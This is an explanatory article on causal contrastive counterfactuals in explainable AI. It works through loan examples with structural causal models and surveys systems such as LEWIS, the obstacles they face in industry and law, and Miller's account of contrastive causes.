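# Causal contrastive counterfactuals in explainable AI: why few systems compute them, and the obstacles

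## What a causal contrastive counterfactual says

A causal contrastive counterfactual is a statement about a decision or event that has already happened. It gives the probability that a specific other outcome would have occurred if some attribute of the case had been different, taking into account whatever else that difference would have changed. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make the outputs of machine-learned systems understandable, want such statements mainly for decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan, hire an applicant or release a prisoner on parole.

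Suppose a bank uses a computer model to decide on loans, and an applicant asks why the bank refused her loan rather than approving it. The refusal is the *fact*, the outcome that occurred, and approval is the *foil*, the alternative she contrasts it with. The choice of foil affects the answer. If she had asked why the bank refused her rather than offering a smaller loan, the answer might have been her debts instead of her income.

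Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a model's output by finding the smallest change to its input that would change that output. This kind of answer, a *nearest counterfactual explanation*, has since become popular. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have received the loan at £45,000. To find such a figure, they search for an input as close as possible to the applicant's own for which the model's output reaches the desired value. They measure closeness by dividing the change in each attribute by that attribute's typical spread in the data and adding up the results, which favours answers where only one or two attributes change. Their definition keeps every variable outside the change as it was, so it doesn't account for how the inputs affect one another.

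An experiment in the same article illustrates that condition. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. For three of them, the answer was a different exam score. For the two black students, it was a different exam score and a different race, with earlier grades unchanged. The calculation does not account for how growing up white might have affected a student's schooling.

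Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that they treated the variables as independent, but argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to a lay audience, and that people don't need them for many purposes.

### Income, savings and three steps

A small example shows the difference a causal model makes. A lender approves an application when income plus twice savings is at least 45, with all amounts in thousands. An applicant has an income of 20 and savings of 5, so her total is 30 and the lender refuses. If her savings stay at 5, she needs an income of 35 to be approved.

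But people who earn more usually save more, and 35 ignores this. The standard tool for taking it into account is the *structural causal model*, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and of background factors. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, describes the framework, much of which is his own work. Here the equation that matters is

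savings = 0.3 × income + background factor.

*Background factors* are the unobserved quantities that, together with the equations, determine what happens in a given case. In this equation, the background factor represents everything other than income that affects a person's savings, such as rent, children or an inheritance. Income has its own background factor, and the lender's rule is the remaining equation.

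A *causal diagram* is a graph of which variables directly affect which, without the equations. Here, it has arrows from income to savings and from each of them to the decision. The arrows run only one way, so a rise in income changes savings, but a windfall in savings does not change income. An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. In the equations, this means replacing the variable's own equation with a constant.

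Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, apply Pearl's three-step procedure of abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction infers the background factor from what did happen. The applicant's savings are 5 and her income is 20, so 5 = 0.3 × 20 + background factor, and the background factor is −1. She saves a little less than her income alone would suggest.
2. Action sets income to a new value, which may be called *x*, and leaves the other equations alone.
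3. Prediction recomputes everything downstream, keeping the background factor at −1. Savings become 0.3*x* − 1. The lender's total becomes *x* + 2(0.3*x* − 1), or 1.6*x* − 2, and it reaches 45 when *x* is 29.375.

The applicant would therefore have needed 9.375 more in income, not 15 more, because her savings would have risen with her income to about 7.8. Abduction makes this answer specific to her. Another refused applicant with the same income of 20 but savings of 7 has a background factor of +1 and would have needed an income of only 26.875.

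The example is a variant of one in Karimi and colleagues, where a home-seeker earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank and saves 30 per cent of salary. In their version, the lender weights the bank balance five times as heavily as salary. The nearest counterfactual explanation is that the home-seeker would get the loan with $5,000 more in the bank. A $10,000 raise would also secure the loan, because it would add $3,000 to the bank balance. If effort is measured as they measure it, with each change taken as a fraction of that attribute's range, the raise takes about half as much effort as the extra $5,000.

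Knock-on effects can also work against the change. Moving a rice paddy uphill to improve the yield may lower the temperature by about one degree Celsius for every hundred metres. If the advice to move assumed the old temperature, the yield predicted at the new temperature could be no better than before.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual explanation leads, in general, to the predicted result only if the attributes it changes affect none of the model's other inputs. In the loan example, savings affect no other input, so raising them from 5 to 12.5 secures approval whether or not the explanation takes the causal model into account. Income affects savings, so to reach an income of 35 with savings still at 5, the applicant would have had to intervene twice, once to earn more and once to keep the extra money out of her savings. Karimi and colleagues suggest calling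 methods that find nearest counterfactual explanations "contrastive" rather than "counterfactual".

Karimi and colleagues also tried to measure the gap on real records. For 50 people in a German credit dataset whom a model had classed as risky, actions based on nearest counterfactual explanations took on average 39 per cent more effort than the easiest causal interventions under one type of model and 65 per cent more under another. These percentages depend on the accuracy of the four-attribute causal diagram they assumed and the linear equations they fitted to it.

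The figure of 35 is right for one purpose, checking records for errors, which Wachter and colleagues wanted their explanations to help people do. If a clerk typed 20 where the payslip said 35, correcting the entry doesn't change the applicant's savings, so she needs to know what the lender would have decided on an income of 35 and savings of 5. The causal calculation is for a different case, in which she had actually earned more.

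### Where the probability comes from

So far the answer at each income has been yes or no, because income and savings together determine the background factor exactly. The person giving the explanation often knows less. Suppose that an outside auditor sees only incomes and decisions, and that the background factor takes the values −4, −1, 2 and 8 equally often at every income. The table shows what the equations give for each value, with the lender's total in brackets.

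| Background factor | Savings at income 20 | Decision | Savings at income 30 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2 | refuse (24) | 5 | refuse (40) |
| −1 | 5 | refuse (30) | 8 | approve (46) |
| 2 | 8 | refuse (36) | 11 | approve (52) |
| 8 | 14 | approve (48) | 17 | approve (64) |

The auditor knows that the applicant had an income of 20 and that the lender refused her. The refusal rules out the last row. The other three remain equally probable, and in two of them the lender approves at an income of 30. The auditor can then state a complete causal contrastive counterfactual: if a refused applicant's income had been 30 instead of 20, the lender would have approved her with probability two thirds.

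Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, give the general rule. For each possible setting of the background factors, work out whether the foil would have occurred under the intervention. Then add up the probabilities of the settings in which it would, using their probabilities given everything known about the case. In symbols, with *u* for the background factors and *k* for what is known, the probability that the outcome would have been *y* had *X* been *x* is

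Pr(*y* had *X* been *x* | *k*) = Σ*u* [1 if *y* occurs under *u* when *X* is set to *x*, otherwise 0] × Pr(*u* | *k*).

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and the auditor's applicants can illustrate all of them.

Questions on the lowest level are about what an observer sees, such as what share of applicants with an income of 30 the lender approves. An observer can find the answer, three quarters, in the records.

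The middle level concerns the effects of an intervention. If a policy set every applicant's income to 30, what share would the lender approve? The answer here is again three quarters, but only because the background factor has the same spread at every income. Suppose instead that wealthy parents raise both a person's income and her savings, and that the records do not mention parents. This is *hidden confounding*, in which two variables under study share an unobserved cause. People who already earned 30 would then have more savings than people whom the policy had raised to 30, so the share approved among the people already earning 30 would overstate the share approved under the policy.

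Questions at the top level are about what would have happened in this case, given what did happen. For the refused applicants on 20, the answer was two thirds. It is lower than three quarters because their refusal shows that they do not have the most favourable background factor.

Information from one level is not generally enough to answer questions on a higher one. In Pearl's example, a shop cannot use sales records alone to predict what will happen if it doubles a price, because past price rises may have happened in different circumstances. An experiment cannot answer a question on the top level either. A drug trial compares people who took the drug with other people who did not, and no one can rerun it on the same patients without the drug.

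Galhotra and colleagues give two lending questions that differ in this way. The first is what the approval rate would have been if all applicants had chosen to repay over 24 months. It can be answered from past records and a causal diagram, by comparing applicants of the same gender and age. The second is what the rate would have been among the applicants the lender refused, if they had all done so. This question belongs to the top level, and records and a diagram are generally not enough to answer it.

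A quantity is *identifiable* when the available data and the stated assumptions uniquely determine it. Pearl describes a procedure that takes assumptions, data and a question, and returns either a formula for the answer or a report that the question is not identifiable. A larger dataset makes the estimate of an identifiable quantity more precise, but it does not make a quantity identifiable. The auditor could say "two thirds" only because the example supplied the equations and the distribution of the background factor.

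### Why researchers recommend them

The case for explanations of this form is older than explainable AI. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. A car crash might be caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each of which has causes of its own. No explanation can include the whole history, and a contrast is one way to indicate which part the questioner wants. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His fondness for good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would equally have been a cause of his going to any of the other places, so it doesn't explain the choice of Melbourne.

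In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton showed how much the choice of foil affects which cause explains an event. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why the famine is in India rather than in another country with the same drought. The explanation for the second contrast may be that the Indian government failed to store food.

But Lipton thought Lewis's test was too weak. If Oxford had invited Lewis as well, the Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Monash and not a cause of his going to Oxford. It would therefore pass the test without explaining why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton proposed instead to look for a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. He admitted that this left hard questions open, including what to do when the two cases differ in several ways.

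Lipton's account of why people ask for contrasts is more useful to a designer of explanations. People can almost never give a full set of conditions that guarantee an event. A contrastive explanation holds fixed everything that the fact and the foil share and gives only what made the difference, and Lipton called the result "sufficiency on the cheap". Contrasts also help people fix problems. If a car belches black smoke, a complete list of the causes is of little use to its owner, since many of them also keep the engine running and removing the wrong one stops the car. The owner does better to ask why the car smokes *rather than running normally*. A refused applicant is in much the same position.

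In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to bring this literature to computer scientists. He thought most of them relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. The first of his four main findings was that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may want to know why she didn't leave it shut, why she didn't open the window instead, or why she didn't let Michael do it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to the first question, but a poor one if the person wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

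Miller also distinguished the foil, which is another *outcome*, from the counterfactual in an analysis of causes, which is another state of the *cause*. A causal contrastive counterfactual contains both. In the auditor's statement, approval is the foil and an income of 30 is the counterfactual value of the attribute.

According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber deny that all why-questions have a foil. They hold that some come from plain curiosity and ask for an unbroken causal chain leading up to the fact, and that people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. An applicant who had hoped for a loan and did not get one fits that description, so the objection does little to weaken the case for contrastive explanations in lending.

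The probability in the statement is harder to reconcile with Miller and Lewis. Miller also found that people get less from probabilities than from causes, and that a statistical generalisation does not satisfy them without a causal explanation behind it. "Two thirds, had your income been 30" does name a cause, which meets part of the objection, but the number may still mean little to the person who receives it. Lewis went further and denied that anyone can explain why a chance process produced one outcome rather than another, because the actual history contains nothing that the other history would have lacked. His objection would apply to a lender who decided by lot, but not to a structural causal model, in which background factors settle the outcome and the probability measures the explainer's ignorance of them.

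White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue from the philosophy of science that single counterfactual cases are not enough. In their example, a bank's system refuses a loan to Mr Jones, who earns $32,000. He learns that $35,000 would have been enough, but not whether the system ignored his salary entirely below that figure, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. White and Garcez therefore want an equation that supports the individual cases, as 1.6*x* − 2 does for the applicant above. However, their equations relate the system's inputs to its output, and the methods that produce them assume that each input can vary independently of the rest. Such an equation could describe the lender's rule perfectly and still miss the link from income to savings.

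Galhotra and colleagues combine contrast, cause and probability in one form of statement. For a person or group with a certain value of an attribute, who received a certain decision from an algorithm, the statement gives the probability that the decision would have been the foil if the attribute had taken some other stated value. They built a system to compute these statements and named it LEWIS, after the philosopher. By their account, few others had tried to do this for explainable AI at the time. In their German credit example, LEWIS estimates that a refused applicant, whom they call Maeve, would have had a 28 per cent probability of approval if the purpose of her loan had been furniture.

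The form has five blanks. The record supplies two of them, the attribute's actual value and the actual decision. The person asking the question chooses the foil and the alternative value. Computing the fifth, the probability, by the three steps requires every structural equation and the distribution of the background factors, a requirement that Galhotra and colleagues themselves call impractical.

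## How few working systems there are

In the introduction to the LEWIS paper, a preprint dated June 2021, Galhotra and colleagues wrote that other researchers had recognised the importance of causal contrastive counterfactuals for explainable AI but had made "very few attempts" to compute them. They gave no count or list, so the remark is the impression of specialists. It applies only to systems that use the probabilities of these counterfactuals to explain an algorithm's output. They noted that scholars in biostatistics, political science, biology, legal reasoning and AI had studied the probabilities themselves extensively.

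### What two reviews found

*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) provides an independent check from the same year. It reviews "model-agnostic" methods, which generate counterfactuals for any model without looking inside it. Chou and colleagues searched Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science for papers on artificial intelligence that mentioned explanation or interpretability together with causes or counterfactuals. The search returned thousands of papers, so they used a topic model, a statistical method that groups documents by the words they share, and kept two of the four groups. From these they picked out by hand the papers on causal and counterfactual explanation, which left 125 from IEEE Xplore, 85 from Scopus and 30 from Web of Science. They may have lost relevant systems by discarding a group about explainable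 AI in healthcare, where they themselves see a particular need for counterfactuals.

Their summary table lists 25 methods and marks only one as based on a formal theory of causality. That method comes from a second 2020 paper by Karimi and others, on *recourse*, which means actions that would lead to a more favourable decision for a person in future. The other 24 include the method of Wachter and colleagues and one by White and Garcez.

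The review by Chou and colleagues counts 26 methods in one place and 18 in another, and its number of Scopus papers rises from 116 to 709 after the removal of duplicates. These inconsistencies don't affect the main finding, because Chou and colleagues state that they knew of no other model-agnostic method that tried to use Pearl's framework. LEWIS, a model-agnostic method from the same year, is not in their table.

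Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, searched the same three databases and the ACM Guide to Computing Literature. Their search terms were narrower, requiring a phrase such as "explainable AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, as well as a word beginning with "causal". They accepted only peer-reviewed papers and excluded those that used causality in its everyday sense, which left 51 papers.

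Most of the 51 do not present anything like LEWIS. Some criticise explainable AI for ignoring causes, and three propose using explanations to suggest which experiments scientists should run. Others borrow single tools from causal inference, or argue that a causal model needs no further explanation. Carloni and colleagues describe only four methods that generate counterfactuals in the causal sense:

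- LEWIS;
- the method of Karimi and colleagues behind the home-seeker example;
- CEILS, by Crupi and others (2022), which also recommends actions to the person concerned;
- ImageCFGen, by Dash and others (2022), which changes attributes of a picture to explain an image classifier.

One review found one method and the other found four, with no overlap. Timing partly explains this, since LEWIS, CEILS and ImageCFGen date from 2021 and 2022. But Karimi's group released both of its methods in 2020, and each review found a different one. Neither team followed up the references in the papers it found. At least five methods therefore existed by 2022, and a more thorough search would probably have found more.

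The evidence for the years since then is indirect. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) describes causal counterfactuals as a separate branch of research and reports that the basic non-causal definition is still very popular in practice. This suggests causal systems remain a minority in 2026, but not that there are still only a handful.

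### Four criteria

A system that delivers causal contrastive counterfactuals has to state a foil, model how the inputs affect one another, answer questions about a particular case or a narrow group and not only about averages, and run on real decisions. A count of papers does not show whether the systems can do these things.

Most of the methods that Chou and colleagues reviewed fail because they don't model the links between inputs. A causal model can matter even when the attribute in question is not an input. Galhotra and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal investigation of an online pricing algorithm that set prices according to how close a customer lived to competitors' stores. The algorithm did not use income, but people who lived further from those stores tended to have lower incomes, so the prices disadvantaged poorer customers. A method that can only vary the algorithm's inputs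 cannot estimate what a customer would have paid if their income had been higher.

"Real decisions" is the hardest criterion to apply. In the table below, any model trained on real records about people meets it, which is a lenient reading.

Besides the five methods from the reviews, the table includes some systems that come close, most of which Carloni and colleagues describe. Katz and others (2017) explain an autonomous system's behaviour with causal chains that link its actions to its intentions and goals. Heskes and others (2020) adapted Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the inputs, to account for causal links between those inputs. In the Actual Causality Canvas (2020), a user builds a causal model, describes a situation and asks why something in it occurred. Outcome Explorer (2021) derives a causal diagram from a dataset, lets the user correct it, and shows how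 the outcome responds when the user changes an input. Lazzari and others (2022) made a causal version of a standard chart that plots one input's average effect on a prediction, and used it on a model that predicts which employees will leave.

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMind, a prototype and the most recent system in the table. FairMind measures how a protected attribute such as gender affects an outcome across a whole dataset, and a large language model then writes up the result.

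| System | States a foil | Models links between inputs | Answers about a case or narrow group | Runs on real decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and others (2017) | Unclear | No, links actions to goals | Yes | Unclear |
| Karimi and colleagues, home-seeker paper (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Model trained on credit records |
| Karimi and others, imperfect knowledge (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, synthetic data |
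| Causal Shapley values (2020) | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Actual Causality Canvas (2020) | Unclear | Yes, in the user's own model | Yes | Unclear |
| LEWIS (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Models trained on three real datasets |
| Outcome Explorer (2021) | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the user's dataset |
| CEILS (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| ImageCFGen (2022) | Yes | Yes, between image attributes | Yes | No, labels for images |
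| Lazzari and others (2022) | No | Yes | No | Model of staff turnover |
| FairMind (2026) | Yes | Yes, from a template | Mostly averages | Census and school records |

"Unclear" marks points that the description in the review does not settle.

On this reading, two systems meet all four criteria: LEWIS and the home-seeker method of Karimi and colleagues. CEILS may be a third. Only LEWIS gives the probability that a past decision would have gone the other way. Karimi and colleagues work out what a person would have to do to get a different decision, and they assume equations that give a yes or no answer rather than a probability.

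On a stricter reading, even these two would not count as working systems. Researchers built the loan models in both the LEWIS example and the experiment by Karimi and colleagues from a public set of German credit records. Neither model decided whether the people in those records got loans, and no bank had to take responsibility for the explanations.

Some developers avoid the problem by making the decision system itself a causal model, leaving no separate black box to explain. Carloni and colleagues describe several that use *Bayesian networks*, graphs in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. In one, by Zapaishchykova and others (2021), a neural network reads CT scans and passes its findings and the patient's age to a Bayesian network that grades pelvic fractures. In another, by Yang and others (2022), experts ruled out impossible causal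 links before an algorithm fitted the network to records of factory faults. These systems show users which variables affect which, but users still have to query the network to learn why one outcome occurred rather than another. The approach also doesn't help someone assessed by a lender's existing model.

### What averages can and cannot replace

Averages are easier to automate than answers about individuals, as FairMind shows. Its users sort their variables into a template devised by Plečko and Bareinboim instead of drawing a full causal diagram. The template has places for the protected attribute, the outcome, the variables through which the attribute affects the outcome, and the *confounders*, which here are variables associated with the attribute that also affect the outcome. It assumes no hidden confounding between these groups. If that assumption holds, fairly simple formulas give the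 average effects from the data alone, without requiring the structural equations.

In one example, Berarducci and colleagues use census records to examine how gender affects the probability of having an income of $50,000 or less. Women in the records are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have an income in that range. Their first causal diagram treats education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator between gender and income. With this diagram, the direct effect of gender accounts for about 16 of the 19 points.

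The second diagram has different confounders, family relationship and native country, and adds occupation to the mediators. With this diagram, the gap is about 17 points, and the total causal effect of gender makes up only 3 per cent of it. Berarducci and colleagues conclude from this that there is no substantial discrimination.

The same records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the diagram. The second diagram is open to question because the relationship variable records, among other things, whether someone is a husband or a wife, which depends on gender. An analyst can discuss such choices at length in a report for colleagues, but a lender that sent causal explanations to refused applicants would have to defend its diagram to each of them.

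### One word in two fields

Working systems are scarce partly because researchers in causal inference and explainable AI mean different things by "counterfactual". Carloni and colleagues point out that in explainable AI the word can refer to any input with a different output, whether or not it is based on a causal model. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) compares the two usages and traces them to fields that developed mostly in parallel.

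Both fields draw on the work of David Lewis, after whom LEWIS is named. Chou and colleagues trace nearest counterfactual explanations to his theory of counterfactuals. They credit Martens and Provost with one of the first algorithms to apply his definition, published in 2014. It explained why a program had put a document in a certain category by finding the smallest set of words whose removal would change the category. It needed no causal model because deleting one word from a document leaves the others unchanged. The assumption that one feature can change without affecting the others became a problem when researchers applied the same idea to people's incomes and savings.

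The vocabulary has become more confused since then. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, complain that researchers use "contrastive", "actionable recourse", "algorithmic recourse" and other terms for similar ideas, and that surveys trying to sort out the terms had found contradictory definitions. This makes the literature harder to search and may be one reason the two reviews found different methods. It also affects which methods developers are likely to use. In the table by Chou and colleagues, 18 of the 24 non-causal methods have public code, so a developer looking for "counterfactuals" can choose from plenty of non-causal software and may never learn that causal counterfactuals exist.

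Some researchers would say that this developer loses nothing. Carloni and colleagues report an argument by Zednik and Boelsen (2022), who compare a bank's lending model with a model that predicts diabetes. The diabetes model only approximates the patient's biology. Entering a lower weight may reduce the predicted risk, but that doesn't mean losing weight would reduce the patient's actual risk. The lending model's output is the decision itself, so it doesn't approximate anything. If the model would approve an applicant when her income is entered as twice what it is, then actually doubling her income would get her the loan.

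This is a good argument about the last step, from the inputs to the decision, but it leaves out how the inputs come to change. For the applicant whose savings would have risen with her income, ignoring that link only makes the target too high. But when changing one input makes another worse, a person can reach the target and still be refused.

### Obstacles in industry

Verma and colleagues give an example of such a refusal. A lender's model takes income and years in the current job as inputs. It rejects an applicant, and the explanation is that a higher income would have been enough. The applicant changes jobs to earn more, which resets the years in the job to zero, and the model rejects the new application. Verma and colleagues suggest that explanations should also state what must not change. A causal model with an arrow from changing jobs to years in the job would have predicted the problem.

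The example is one of twelve obstacles that they think kept companies from using counterfactual explanations widely. The list is informed opinion, based partly on their experience at a start-up that monitors machine-learning models. They did not survey companies, so it doesn't show how much each obstacle matters. They argue that most of these obstacles affect even the weaker, non-causal methods. A developer of a causal system would face them too, and would also have to get a causal model.

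That extra work accounts for two of the twelve. Most datasets come without structural equations, and a complete set is almost impossible to obtain, although Verma and colleagues think a partial set is enough for useful explanations. Most data in research and industry are also purely observational. Records that track how the same people's attributes change over time would help researchers learn what affects what.

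Other obstacles would remain even with a perfect causal model. Banks often update their lending models, so if someone is refused a loan in March, a statement about what would have secured approval then stays true but may be useless by June if the bank has replaced the model. People also need to be able to ask again when their circumstances change. But anyone who can put enough questions to a model can infer something about the people in its training data, so offering this service puts customers' privacy at risk.

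The effort might not be worthwhile, either. Chou and colleagues cite experiments by Zheng and others in which causal information improved the decisions of people new to a task, but not of those who already knew something about it.

### How hard the search is

Artelt and colleagues reviewed research on how hard counterfactuals are to compute and found that all of it was about the non-causal kind. The usual question is whether any change to the input, up to a given size, would alter the model's output. This is computationally hard to answer for ensembles, which combine several models, and for most single models. In many cases it is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for answering it in every case would also solve a very large class of other problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The exceptions include decision trees and models in which raising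 an input can only push the output in one direction. Artelt and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, it is hard to find a change that is guaranteed to be no larger than a fixed multiple of the smallest one that would alter the output.

If no input affects any other, the minimal intervention is the same as the smallest change to the input. The non-causal search is therefore a special case of the causal search, so the causal search cannot be easier in general.

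But computing a causal contrastive counterfactual does not always require a search. If the applicant asks whether an income of 30 would have been enough, she has already named the change. The system only has to add up the probabilities of the background factors under which the lender would have approved her at that income, and the results on searching do not apply to that calculation.

Computational hardness has not stopped developers from building non-causal methods. Most of these are heuristics, which find a change that works but cannot guarantee that it is the smallest. Developers of causal systems could accept the same compromise, so complexity is a weak explanation for why so few causal systems exist. Complexity matters more to legislators, since a law that required the smallest possible change could require something that no one can compute in a reasonable time.

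### What the law asks for

Verma and colleagues note that legal requirements are one reason for developing explanations, but in 2021 they still listed acceptance by regulators as an unsolved problem. European law does not obviously require a causal model. Chou and colleagues quote Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". They take this to mean that people have a right to an explanation, but the quoted words do not mention one. The more recent EU AI Act is more direct. According to a summary by Nisevic and others (2024), quoted by Artelt and colleagues, the Act gives people subject to an algorithmic decision the right to an explanation of it, but the summary does not specify what kind.

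Wachter and colleagues proposed nearest counterfactual explanations with the data protection regulation in mind, and argued that these explanations could meet its requirements. If they are right, a lender can comply using only its own model and the applicant's record, so it has no legal reason to take on the work of building a causal diagram or the risk that an applicant will dispute it.

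## Stating the question: which contrast, and which system

Before looking at any data, the developer of a causal system has to decide what question it will answer. A loan applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" has not said what she is comparing the refusal with, or whether she is asking about the lender's model or her own finances. Either choice can change the answer, even when everyone agrees on the causal equations.

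### Two kinds of contrast

*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) turns philosophers' idea of contrast into definitions that a program could apply. Miller distinguishes two kinds of why-question. An *alternative* question contrasts the fact with something that did not happen in the same case, as in "Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me?" A *congruent* question contrasts it with something that did happen in another case, as in "Why did the lender refuse me but approve my neighbour?"

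Suppose the applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 5 has a neighbour with the same income but savings of 14, which gives him a total of 48. The answer to the congruent question is her savings alone, because their incomes are the same. The alternative question has a wider answer, since either more income or more savings would have led to approval. A system that treated every question as an alternative one might tell her about her income, which does not explain why the lender treated them differently.

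Congruent questions are easier in one respect, because both cases are real and no one has to work out what a hypothetical approval would have looked like. Congruent questions can also compare two versions of a model. If a bank updates its model and the same applicant then gets a different decision, the reason may be a change in one of the equations rather than in anything about her. Causal contrastive counterfactuals, however, answer alternative questions.

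Miller follows Lipton in rejecting Temple's argument that "Why P rather than Q?" only means "Why P and not Q?" His example is a program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders by five features. Someone who knows only that the animal in a picture has four wings cannot fully explain why the program classified it as a bee, because the other four features also mattered. But they can explain why it classified the animal as a bee rather than a fly, since flies have two wings.

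### What makes the difference

To say which features explain a contrast, Miller needs a definition of *actual causation*, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what generally causes events of that kind. The obvious test is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause, but a hiring example in *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) shows that this test can fail. Billy rejects religious candidates, Cindy rejects candidates who are not religious, and one rejection is enough to rule a candidate out. Billy rejects a religious candidate, but if she had not been religious, Cindy would have rejected her instead. By this test, her religion did not cause her rejection, which is an odd conclusion.

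Miller uses a definition by Halpern and Pearl, in Halpern's later version, that deals with such cases. An attribute's value is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

1. The attribute had that value, and the event occurred.
2. With some other value, the event would not have occurred, provided that certain other variables stayed as they actually were. The analyst may choose which variables these are, and may choose none.
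3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

Cindy did not reject the candidate. If we hold that fixed and change only the candidate's religion, Billy does not reject her either and she gets the job, so her religion was an actual cause. A causal contrastive counterfactual lets Cindy's decision change along with everything else. It gives a probability of zero that the candidate would have got the job had she not been religious, because Cindy would then have rejected her. That probability is correct, but someone looking for discrimination could easily misread it.

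Miller defines a *contrastive cause* as a pair of assignments of values to the same set of variables. The first assignment is at least part of an actual cause of the fact. The second would be at least part of an actual cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the causal model allows. Each variable must have a different value in the two assignments, which is how Miller expresses Lipton's idea that an explanation should mention only what differs. The set of variables must also be as large as the other conditions permit.

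The program in his example uses this table, and answers "unknown" for any combination of features that is not in it.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the program outputs "bee". Each of the five features is an actual cause of this output, because changing any one of them would have produced a different output. If the question is why the program output "bee" rather than "fly", three of the five features don't help explain the difference, because a fly also has six legs and five compound eyes. The two contrastive causes are a stinger rather than no stinger, and four wings rather than two. Both would have to change for the program to output "fly". Removing only the stinger would give "unknown", because the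 table has no animal with four wings and no stinger. Miller proves that, in general, making all such changes together brings about the foil.

A bee differs from a beetle in three features and from a spider in all five, so those foils would give longer answers. If the person asking gives no foil, there are five actual causes and no reason to prefer any of them. The system then has to list all five or guess which foil the person had in mind.

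This problem is easy to miss when a decision has only two outcomes, because a refusal then has only one alternative. Suppose the lender in the earlier example also makes a smaller loan when income plus twice savings is at least 40. With the applicant's savings rising as before, an income of 26.25 would have got her the smaller loan, and 29.375 the full one. Neither figure is the single correct answer unless she says which loan she had hoped for.

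### The lender's model and the applicant's finances

Some questions, such as whether a clerk's typing error changed the decision, concern only the lender's model. The lender can answer them by rerunning the model with a different figure. No one can rerun the applicant's past, so answering what would have happened if she had earned more requires a causal model of the world outside the lender's computer.

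Beckers calls answers to these two kinds of question *model explanations* and *action-guiding explanations*. He extends the home-seeker example to show how they can differ. In his version, a person's savings are an initial deposit plus 30 per cent of income, and the bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings is more than 225,000. An applicant earns 75,000 and made an initial deposit of 2,500, so her savings are 25,000. Her total is 200,000, so the bank refuses her.

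The bank's rule does not use the initial deposit, so changing the deposit on the form will not change the decision as long as the applicant's income and savings stay the same. But if she had started with a deposit of just over 7,500, her savings would have been just over 30,000 and the bank would have approved her. Whether the deposit matters therefore depends on whether the question is about the rule or about the applicant.

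The opposite can happen too. In the same example, people with savings of more than 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box at the bank, so every applicant with a box gets a loan. A program trained to predict the bank's decisions might learn to rely on the box. Changing the entry for the box might then change the program's prediction, but renting a box would not get anyone a loan.

A developer therefore has to decide which system an explanation is about. An attribute's importance to the model is weak evidence of its importance to the person, and a question that seems to be about the model, such as "Did my deposit matter?", may be about the person.

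### Is the true causal model necessary?

Karimi, who was first author on the home-seeker paper, has since made a much broader claim. In *Position* (2026), he argues that researchers in explainable AI disagree about methods and measures because they do not aim at the one thing that would settle their disputes, the causal model of the system being explained. He supports this with two theorems stating that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for explanation. His argument has five steps.

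1. Explainable AI comes down to six questions: two about the data, two about how the model works and two about individual decisions. The last two are why the model made a specific decision for a given input, and why the decision would differ if the input had been different.
2. An answer to any of these questions is "accurate and complete" if it is exactly what the true structural causal model predicts.
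3. The true model determines what an observer would see, what any intervention would do and what would have happened in any particular case. It is therefore sufficient for answering all six questions.
4. Any two different causal models, within the class under consideration, give different answers to at least one of the six.
5. A model that differs from the true one in any equation, or in the distribution of the background factors, therefore gets at least one of the six wrong. So the true model is necessary.

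The fifth step follows almost by definition from the second and fourth. According to the fourth, a different model gives a different answer to some question, and according to the second, a different answer is wrong. The derivation uses no facts about AI systems or what people need from an explanation.

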